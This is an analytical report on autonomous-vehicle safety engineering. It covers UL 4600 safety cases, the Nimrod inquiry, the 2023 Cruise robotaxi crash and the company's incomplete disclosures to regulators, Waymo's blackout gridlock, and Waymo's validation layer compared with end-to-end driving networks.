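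The figure of 50,000 trips is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The route was 11.2 miles long, so the trips come to about 560,000 miles. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per 30 million miles, by the estimate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used for RSS. A driver ten times as dangerous would still have an 83% chance of covering 560,000 miles without a fatal accident. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) includes field testing and "proven in use" among the common arguments for the safety of autonomous vehicles.

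### What UL 4600 requires and what it leaves open

The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. It was the car industry's first standard dedicated to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It covers the quality of the safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, who led its development.

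The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, software tools, maintenance over the vehicle's life and interaction with people who aren't driving. The developer can leave out topics that don't apply to the vehicle. The standard also covers the effects of misleading sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulations. The developer has to keep a log of hazards but can use any reasonable method to find them.

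Koopman has illustrated the approach with a safety case for avoiding pedestrians, which UL Standards & Engagement summarises as "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". Both statements depend on what counts as a detected pedestrian. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian, so a car could satisfy both statements and still hit her.

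UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Conformity therefore means the safety argument is reasonably complete and well formed, and two companies could both conform while accepting very different risks. The standard also excludes road testing and the ethics of releasing a product. The exclusion of road testing matters for the Tempe crash because a test car with a safety operator needs its own safety case, covering how the company selects, trains and monitors the operator.

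Outsiders may also learn little from an assessment. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the main contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the developer. The assessment report describes how far the developer has met the standard, and the developer doesn't have to show the safety case itself to anyone outside the company.

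Despite these gaps, the approach has spread. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the March 2023 edition of the standard added lorries. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's own safety case approach, and the UN rules of June 2026 make a safety case a legal requirement. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* combines UL 4600 with an ISO document that covers risk criteria and validation metrics, which could partly make up for the missing pass mark.

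### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case that was sound when written can become wrong after a software update or a move to another city. Developers can watch for this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds attached to claims in the case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim and the team has to investigate, even if nobody has been hurt.

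For claim 1 in the fragment, the indicator could be how often the system discards the past positions of an object within 60 m. For claim 3, it could be the share of emergencies in which braking takes longer than one second to begin. A company that relies on an operator could measure how long the operator looks away from the road.

Such indicators can give a warning that crash statistics don't. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Someone with only this record might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem, but Uber's recordings of its operators would have led to a very different conclusion.

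Uber no longer develops its own automated cars, but it offers rides in other companies' vehicles. In its safety guidelines, Uber (2025) asks these partners for monthly reports on predictive measures and on outcomes such as collisions. It also encourages them to write safety cases, but assesses their submissions "without verifying assumptions and artifacts supporting their safety approach". The partners remain responsible for deciding whether their vehicles are safe enough.

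Developers have also wanted more help with writing the argument. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the lack of guidance on writing effective arguments among the main criticisms of safety cases. The University of York in England has since published two guides for autonomous systems. AMLAS (2021) covers machine-learning components, and SACE (2022) covers the whole system and its surroundings.

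AMLAS starts with a safety requirement for the whole system and derives requirements for the learned component from it. The team then builds an argument for each later stage, from data and training to model verification and deployment in the machine. In the pedestrian example, the 60 m limit would become a requirement for the detector, and the team would have to show that the training data contain enough people with bicycles at night. SACE adds questions that can't be settled by testing the detector, such as what the vehicle should do when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The team develops the argument alongside the system, while the design can still be changed.

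### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry report, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

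Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing its safety case became a matter of paperwork. Uber's 50,000 trips could have encouraged the same assumption about the Tempe route.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases more generally, including in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Her main objection is confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

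Leveson also pointed out that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation. Comparing similar platforms with and without safety cases would be more informative.

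The objection about bias is stronger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it credible, although they reject the criticism that developers produce safety cases only at the end of a project. They also note that nobody has established whether most safety activities, including safety cases, are effective and worth their cost. Bias could also affect an ordinary test report, since a developer who expects a car to pass may choose easy tests. A safety case at least sets out the developer's reasoning so that others can challenge it.

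Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. In his view, a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he recalls that his review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". He lists their failings, including excessive length, obscure language, audits that looked only at process, and a lack of input from operators. The lack of operator input is relevant to Tempe, where the operators knew that people crossed the road outside crossings but the software specification didn't provide for it.

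Independent review is one remedy, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure. Review under UL 4600 has a similar weakness. According to the unofficial guide, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor could therefore confirm that every claim has evidence attached without discovering that the evidence is poor. A reviewer needs the expertise and authority to challenge the technical argument, and ideally shouldn't depend on the developer for a salary or the next contract.

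Another remedy is to search explicitly for reasons why the argument might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. The team records each one and then either shows that it doesn't apply or changes the design or the argument. For the pedestrian fragment, defeaters could include the following:

- The system might treat a person and the bicycle they are pushing as two objects, and lose track of both when they overlap.
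- The emergency brake might rely on the same kind of sensor as the driving system and miss the same people.
- Braking might take longer than a second when the computer is tracking a large crowd.
- A person who starts to cross slowly might break into a run.

Someone can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim, such as that the vehicle will hit a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. At Uber, the writer of a countercase could have asked the operators what they saw on the route and checked how the software handled it. This would probably have quickly revealed the missing goal for pedestrians and the delay before braking.

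The team can't find every defeater, and it won't be able to resolve all those it finds. It should record the remaining doubts so that whoever approves the vehicle knows which risks they are accepting. Employees also need to be able to raise a problem that could delay the project. After the crash, Uber made its operational safety team independent of the development and testing teams, and let any employee ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern.

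## The Cruise crash of 2023: fallback behaviour and disclosure

Uber's fallback was a person in the driver's seat, but a car without a driver needs a programmed fallback. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. As its fallback, it then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

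Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reviews, after blacking out parts of Exponent's. Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, used them to reconstruct the crash. The table follows the timeline that Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together, with times counted from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

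| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing ahead, against the signal | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m ahead of it | 30 km/h |
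| −0.25 | The robotaxi's system sends braking and steering commands | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her; its front wheel runs over her 0.2 seconds later | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back | Up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop | Up to 12 km/h |
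| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 6 m (20 feet) further on | 0 |

### Before the impact

The woman crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The system correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating and gained 13 km/h while she was in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. The extra speed also left less time to react to a surprise.

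Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its system predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. Cruise staff later said that expecting the system to track a pedestrian through such a crash was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if its system had reacted to the first collision. A reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. However, Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if its system had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane.

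Koopman therefore argues that the robotaxi could have avoided her, and the timings support him. The first collision gave it more than two seconds' warning. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was roughly 23 m from the point where it ran her over. Even allowing half a second to react, gentle braking of about 1.6 m/s² would have been enough.

The missing requirements are that the prediction component must look for collisions between other road users, and that the planner must slow down when one seems likely or has just happened nearby. A tester can check both in simulation by making a car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and varying where the pedestrian lands.

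### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or make it pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software misjudged the woman's position. It inferred the point of impact from the tracking data just before the collision, when the lidar sensors detected little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. It therefore placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop used for a frontal impact. Unlike at Tempe, where changing labels had caused much of the trouble, the woman's label didn't affect the choice of fallback, because the software treated everything that wasn't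 a vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it shouldn't have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It would have stayed still if it had identified the point of impact correctly or if its map had been right.

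Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. As Koopman notes, the crash shows why designers have to look for functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448, as well as failures and faults.

A general check on the car's condition ended the dragging. Cruise's system had five "degraded states", ranging from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the day to a complete loss of the main driving system. The mismatch between the wheels triggered one of these states. Without that trigger, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). Five seconds passed between the wheel spin and the final stop, although a car travelling at 12 km/h can stop in less than one second by braking at 4 m/s². One of the side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track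 them.

### Specifying a minimal risk condition

The robotaxi dragged the woman while trying to reach a minimal risk condition, so Cruise had implemented the usual requirement for a fallback. Despite the name, as Koopman points out, the remaining risk need not be minimal. For a car that has just hit something, a useful specification also has to state when the car may move again. The following requirements would have covered this crash:

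- After hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car stays still until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or touching it. Failing to detect anyone doesn't count. A tester can hide a dummy under the car, out of the lidar's view.
- The system assumes that a person it has lost track of near the car is still there. A tester can delete a pedestrian's track while replaying a recorded drive.
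- When the point of impact is uncertain, the system chooses the response for the most dangerous plausible one.
- A remote operator looks at the scene and approves any further movement. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.
- If a wheel slips or something resists the car's movement after a collision, the car stops within one second.

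The fourth requirement is also one of the main recommendations in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), along with keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing.

Staying still has risks too, since another vehicle might hit the stationary car. Suppose waiting 30 seconds for an operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and driving off with someone underneath is certain to cause one. Moving at once is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. A system that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her can't justify an estimate that low. Waiting would be far more dangerous on a motorway, so the specification has to account for the type of road.

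The November 2023 recall covered the collision-detection software on 950 driverless systems. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. This remedy is narrower than the list above. Cruise described the defect as a wrong choice of response after certain collisions, such as one with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. In the recall report, Cruise did not explain how the new software recognises such a collision or offer a remedy for the failure to anticipate the first collision.

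Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise didn't pause all its driverless cars until 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits.

### What Cruise recorded and what it disclosed

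Cruise had good evidence of the dragging within hours. A 45-second video of it, with nine views from the car's cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6:28 a.m. An engineer worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. At 6 a.m. staff discussed it in a meeting of more than 100 people.

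That day Cruise briefed the US road safety regulator (NHTSA), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a senior company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Yet nobody from Cruise mentioned it to NHTSA or the DMV. Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection disrupted the video. In the afternoon the city's transport, police and fire officials watched the same video without interruption, noticed the second movement and asked about it. The DMV later learned of the movement from another agency.

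The connection doesn't explain the omission in the written reports. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report left out the dragging, although the company had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour earlier. The second, a week later, stated that there were no updates. A paralegal prepared both, and nobody else reviewed the second. Only the third report, due after 30 days, described the dragging. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, hours after its leaders knew otherwise.

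The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid rides, received the video on 19 October with a written account that mentioned the attempt to pull over but not the dragging. Cruise offered to settle for $75,000, and the CPUC asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full details. Cruise eventually paid that amount, $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum penalty. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight, including reports on software updates and traffic violations. Cruise also paid the woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

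The permit suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines. The DMV cited both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise later cut its workforce by 24%, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a three-year agreement, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine and set up a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

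A company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial, but the admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also noted that the firm's review quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's.

The missing requirements apply to the organisation, since a better recorder would have changed none of this. Its incident team should receive the collision video as soon as it is ready and question the remote operators at once. Cruise waited more than a week to question them. The first report to a regulator should describe every movement of the car until its final stop, and the company should correct the report when new facts emerge. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve each report.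 Koopman adds that remote operators should call the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury. He found no sign that anyone at Cruise had done so, and a bystander made the call.

### When a whole fleet stops

Before the crash, San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars that stopped and got in the way of traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move out of the road quickly after a collision. Two years after the crash, stationary cars run by Waymo, another robotaxi company, caused serious disruption.

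On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, reported that the cars also blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service.

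In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company also said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark lights. That figure would be more informative alongside the number of times a car got stuck.

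For one car, stopping to request a check is a sensible precaution. Suppose ten remote operators handle these requests, and each request takes 30 seconds. A single car gets an answer almost at once, but if 200 cars send requests at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes. The power cut may therefore have acted as a common-cause failure, because it switched off the traffic lights and also overloaded the operators who were meant to help cars cope without them.

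Waymo's explanation fits this. The company told Reuters (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025) that it had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to the fleet's current size. It is also sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that Waymo plans to improve its emergency protocols and work more closely with the city.

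Information about power cuts deals with only one cause. A failure of the mobile network could affect just as many cars and also cut them off from the operators. Koopman told Reuters that an earthquake "would have been a problem". He and another expert, Cummings, want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

Such a permit could require the company to show how many cars can request help at once before the wait exceeds a set limit, such as one minute. It should also specify what a car does when nobody answers. That has to depend on why the car stopped. If a traffic light is out, the car can take its turn or at least keep out of the intersection. If someone may be under the car, it should stay where it is no matter how long the wait is.

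## Waymo's validation layer and the dispute over end-to-end driving

A fallback takes over only after normal driving has failed. Waymo tries to prevent that failure with another component, which checks every path the driving software proposes before the car follows it. Waymo argues that a single network that turns camera images into steering commands is too opaque to trust. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built their systems around single networks because they believe hand-designed parts limit how well a car can drive.

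### From the sensors to a checked path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company article from December 2025, describes a foundation model, meaning a large network that engineers train broadly and then adapt to several tasks. It has three parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings and reacts quickly. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself.
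- The driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane looks clear, this part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.
- The world decoder uses the output of the other two. It predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so it uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do, a process called distillation. The student models run in the car and drive it. A student can lose a rare skill with hardly any change in its average score, so testing the teacher is not enough, and the student has to pass the same test on the car's own computer.

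Embeddings can carry details that no programmer would think to list, but people can't read them. Waymo therefore has the model also output objects, their attributes and the road layout in a readable form. Engineers can compare this output with what was on the road, and the car can use it for safety checks while driving. The output doesn't fully explain the car's decisions, because the decoder also uses the embeddings. It could choose a bad path even when the object list is perfect, so the path itself has to be checked too.

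Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes the validation layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo doesn't explain what the car does next. It could request another trajectory, brake, or start a fallback, and these options take different amounts of time. If a second attempt took 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) would travel 4.5 m in that time.

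### How independent is an AI-based checker?

Waymo also calls the layer "independent". In the Simplex architecture, engineers can trust the switch because it is simple enough to verify. Part of the Waymo layer's task is equally simple, since checking whether a path requires harder braking than the tyres allow takes only arithmetic. But to judge whether a path risks a collision, the layer must locate people and predict their movements. To enforce traffic law, it must interpret signals such as a flashing light on a bus. Learned components are a reasonable choice for these tasks, but they can fail in the same ways as the planner.

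Two components can be separate in one respect and share a weakness in another:

| What the planner and checker might share | Possible result | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer or power supply | One fault stops both | Crash the planner on purpose and see whether the checker still responds |
| Sensor readings | Glare hides a cyclist from both | Blind one sensor at a time on a test track |
| Object list | Both overlook a pedestrian who is missing from the list | Delete a pedestrian from the list while replaying a drive |
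| Training data | Neither recognises an unusual vehicle | Stage scenes that are absent from the training data |
| Specification | Neither has a rule for the situation | Ask outsiders which rules apply, then test each one |

According to Waymo's December article, the world decoder that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the checker apparently gets some of its information from the model it checks. A planner's own uncertainty is useful to a checker, but a flaw in the decoder could affect both the trajectory and the check, unless the checker has other information that reveals the danger.

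Waymo also adapts its offline tools from the foundation model behind its driving software. A Simulator creates traffic situations for training and testing the software, and a Critic looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". However, because the Critic and the driving software come from the same model, the Critic may overlook some of the same mistakes. Waymo gives no figures for how much the components' errors overlap.

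### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

The overlap matters more than it might seem. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of these paths. If the two fail independently, the car follows a dangerous path once in a million hours. Now suppose that a share c of the dangerous paths comes from a blind spot that both components have, so that the checker always misses them. If the planner's rate is r and the checker misses a share m of the other dangerous paths, the combined rate is

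r × (c + (1 − c) × m).

With c = 5%, this is 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about one in 20,000 hours. That is roughly 50 times the rate for independent components. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if engineers make the checker ten times better at catching everything outside the blind spot:

| Share of dangerous paths from a shared blind spot | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
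|---|---|---|
| None | One in 1,000,000 hours | One in 10,000,000 hours |
| 0.1% | One in 500,000 hours | One in 910,000 hours |
| 1% | One in 91,000 hours | One in 99,000 hours |
| 5% | One in 19,600 hours | One in 20,000 hours |
| 20% | One in 4,980 hours | One in 5,000 hours |

With a 5% overlap, the better checker barely changes the risk, while halving the overlap would nearly halve it. Based on these illustrative numbers, a team with a fairly good checker should probably focus on making the two components fail differently.

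It is hard to show that a checker is this good. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous paths, a company would need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. If one comes up every 1,000 hours of driving, that takes three million hours. In 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. If the cars average 15 mph, three million hours would take about five months, during which Waymo couldn't change the software. Simulation is faster, but a simulator with the same gap as the checker might never generate the scene that exposes it. The company also has to notice each miss, and the car's own records may contain no sign of trouble when both components classify a path as safe.

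Mobileye, the company behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, applies similar arithmetic to sensing. Its design has one channel that perceives the road with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar, and each builds a complete picture of the surroundings. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues argued in 2017 that this makes testing feasible, because a developer can measure a failure that happens once in 1,000 hours far more easily than one that happens once in a million. The channels don't have to be fully independent. It is enough to know a limit k such that

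P(both fail) ≤ k × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

Independent channels have k = 1. If each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and they share 5% of their failures, k is about 50. Measuring k requires counting how often both channels fail together, but testing each channel separately was supposed to avoid counting such rare events. Engineers can instead rely partly on physical differences between sensors, since low sun blinds a camera but not a radar.

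Waymo uses the same three kinds of sensor but combines their readings early. Lidar measures shapes precisely, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. Combining the readings early helps when each sensor has only weak evidence, such as a faint outline and a faint echo from the same cyclist. However, a mistake in the fusion encoder can lose an object that all three sensors detected, whereas one of several separate channels may well keep it.

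Separate channels have drawbacks too. Each has less information than a fused system, and if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it also brakes for the false alarms of both. Waymo could keep its fused system for driving and give the validation layer a simpler obstacle detector that uses the raw lidar readings. That would protect against an object missing from the shared list, though not against a misunderstood traffic rule.

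### The case for a single network

Tesla switched to an end-to-end design after first using explicit modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company used to prefer modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla then scrapped its old code. A programmer writing explicit driving rules would have to decide, for example, how much sharp braking for the passengers is worth an extra 20 cm of space for a cyclist. A network can learn this kind of judgement from recordings of people driving.

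Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, has contrasted his company's method with the "classical robotics approach", which divides driving into components and engineers them largely by hand. Wayve trains one model for the whole task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Waymo and Wayve both appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more data and computing power often overtake systems with built-in human knowledge.

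Hand-written interfaces can also discard information the planner needs. If the perception module passes on only "pedestrian, 12 m away, standing", the planner can't account for her leaning forward to look past a parked van. In Tempe, Uber's system lost useful information through a rule that discarded an object's past positions when its class changed. A network trained on whole sequences wouldn't contain that rule, although it might have learned a different mistake that nobody could find by reading the code.

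Waymo agrees with much of this. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that engineers can't simply list a set of variables sufficient for driving. Waymo has also consolidated its many specialised models, such as separate ones for pedestrians and traffic lights, into fewer, larger ones. In its August article, Waymo calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti".

Waymo objects to giving up the remaining divisions. In 2024 it published EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that goes directly from camera images to a planned path. EMMA handled complex scenes well but was poor at spatial reasoning and took a lot of computing power to run. Such models can also take a long and unpredictable time to respond, which is dangerous if someone steps out from behind a parked car. Dolgov considers this design an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

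Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, made a similar claim in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo has tried both approaches, so its opinion deserves some weight, but it published no test results with this claim. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with a long head start, and the argument doesn't settle the debate.

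End-to-end systems can keep some checks. EMMA, a single network, outputs readable objects and road features as well as a path. These outputs may help engineers find errors, but they don't prove that the network used the objects when it chose the path. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 the company described an "Emergency Reflex" that it trains in simulation and could connect to additional sensors. Understanding AI found no details of how the sub-system works. A reader of the article gave the example of Comma.ai, whose driver-assistance product runs an end-to-end network alongside a separate safety processor that checks the messages going to the car. A driver supervises that system, so it is a less demanding case than a robotaxi.

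Modular and end-to-end designs have moved closer together. Waymo trains all three parts of its model jointly, so an error in the chosen path leads to adjustments in both encoders. Its head of research, Drago Anguelov, argues that "end-to-end" describes a training method rather than an architecture. On this view, Waymo has a modular design with end-to-end training, and its engineers can still test the encoder's object list separately. Anguelov also acknowledges that there is no consensus on whether a single component is best.

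The companies still disagree about sensors and maps. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and some of Waymo's rivals consider detailed maps unnecessary. A safety case probably depends more on whether a checker outside the driving network can reject a path, and on what information that checker uses. An end-to-end network whose external checker has its own lidar could be easier to defend than a modular system whose checker relies on the planner's object list.

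### The safety case and the crash record

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release software. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the method. The case's main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Victor, a Waymo safety researcher, lists three layers of the case in a set of slides: the system's architecture, its behaviour on the road, and the operation of the fleet. The acceptance criteria for hazards in the car's behaviour take into account the severity of the potential harm and the car's role in the conflict.

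Before a release, staff from across the company compare the software's performance with targets they set in advance, then make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria for this decision and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make the decision. For the validation layer, it would be useful to set a maximum rate at which the layer and the planner fail together, and to gather evidence about the weaknesses they share.

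Waymo treats its crash record as a check on this process after release. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
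| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

For the first row, Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this row if it can't get the police report in time.

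The reduction varies a lot by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

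Such comparisons depend on what counts as a crash. Robotaxi companies have to report far more minor collisions than people do. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and adjusts the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the other rows for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse there. It also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

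Waymo's injury figures may be lower partly because its cars often drive empty, whereas a car with a human driver always contains at least one person who could get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty cars can't explain the figures for people outside the car, however. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate.

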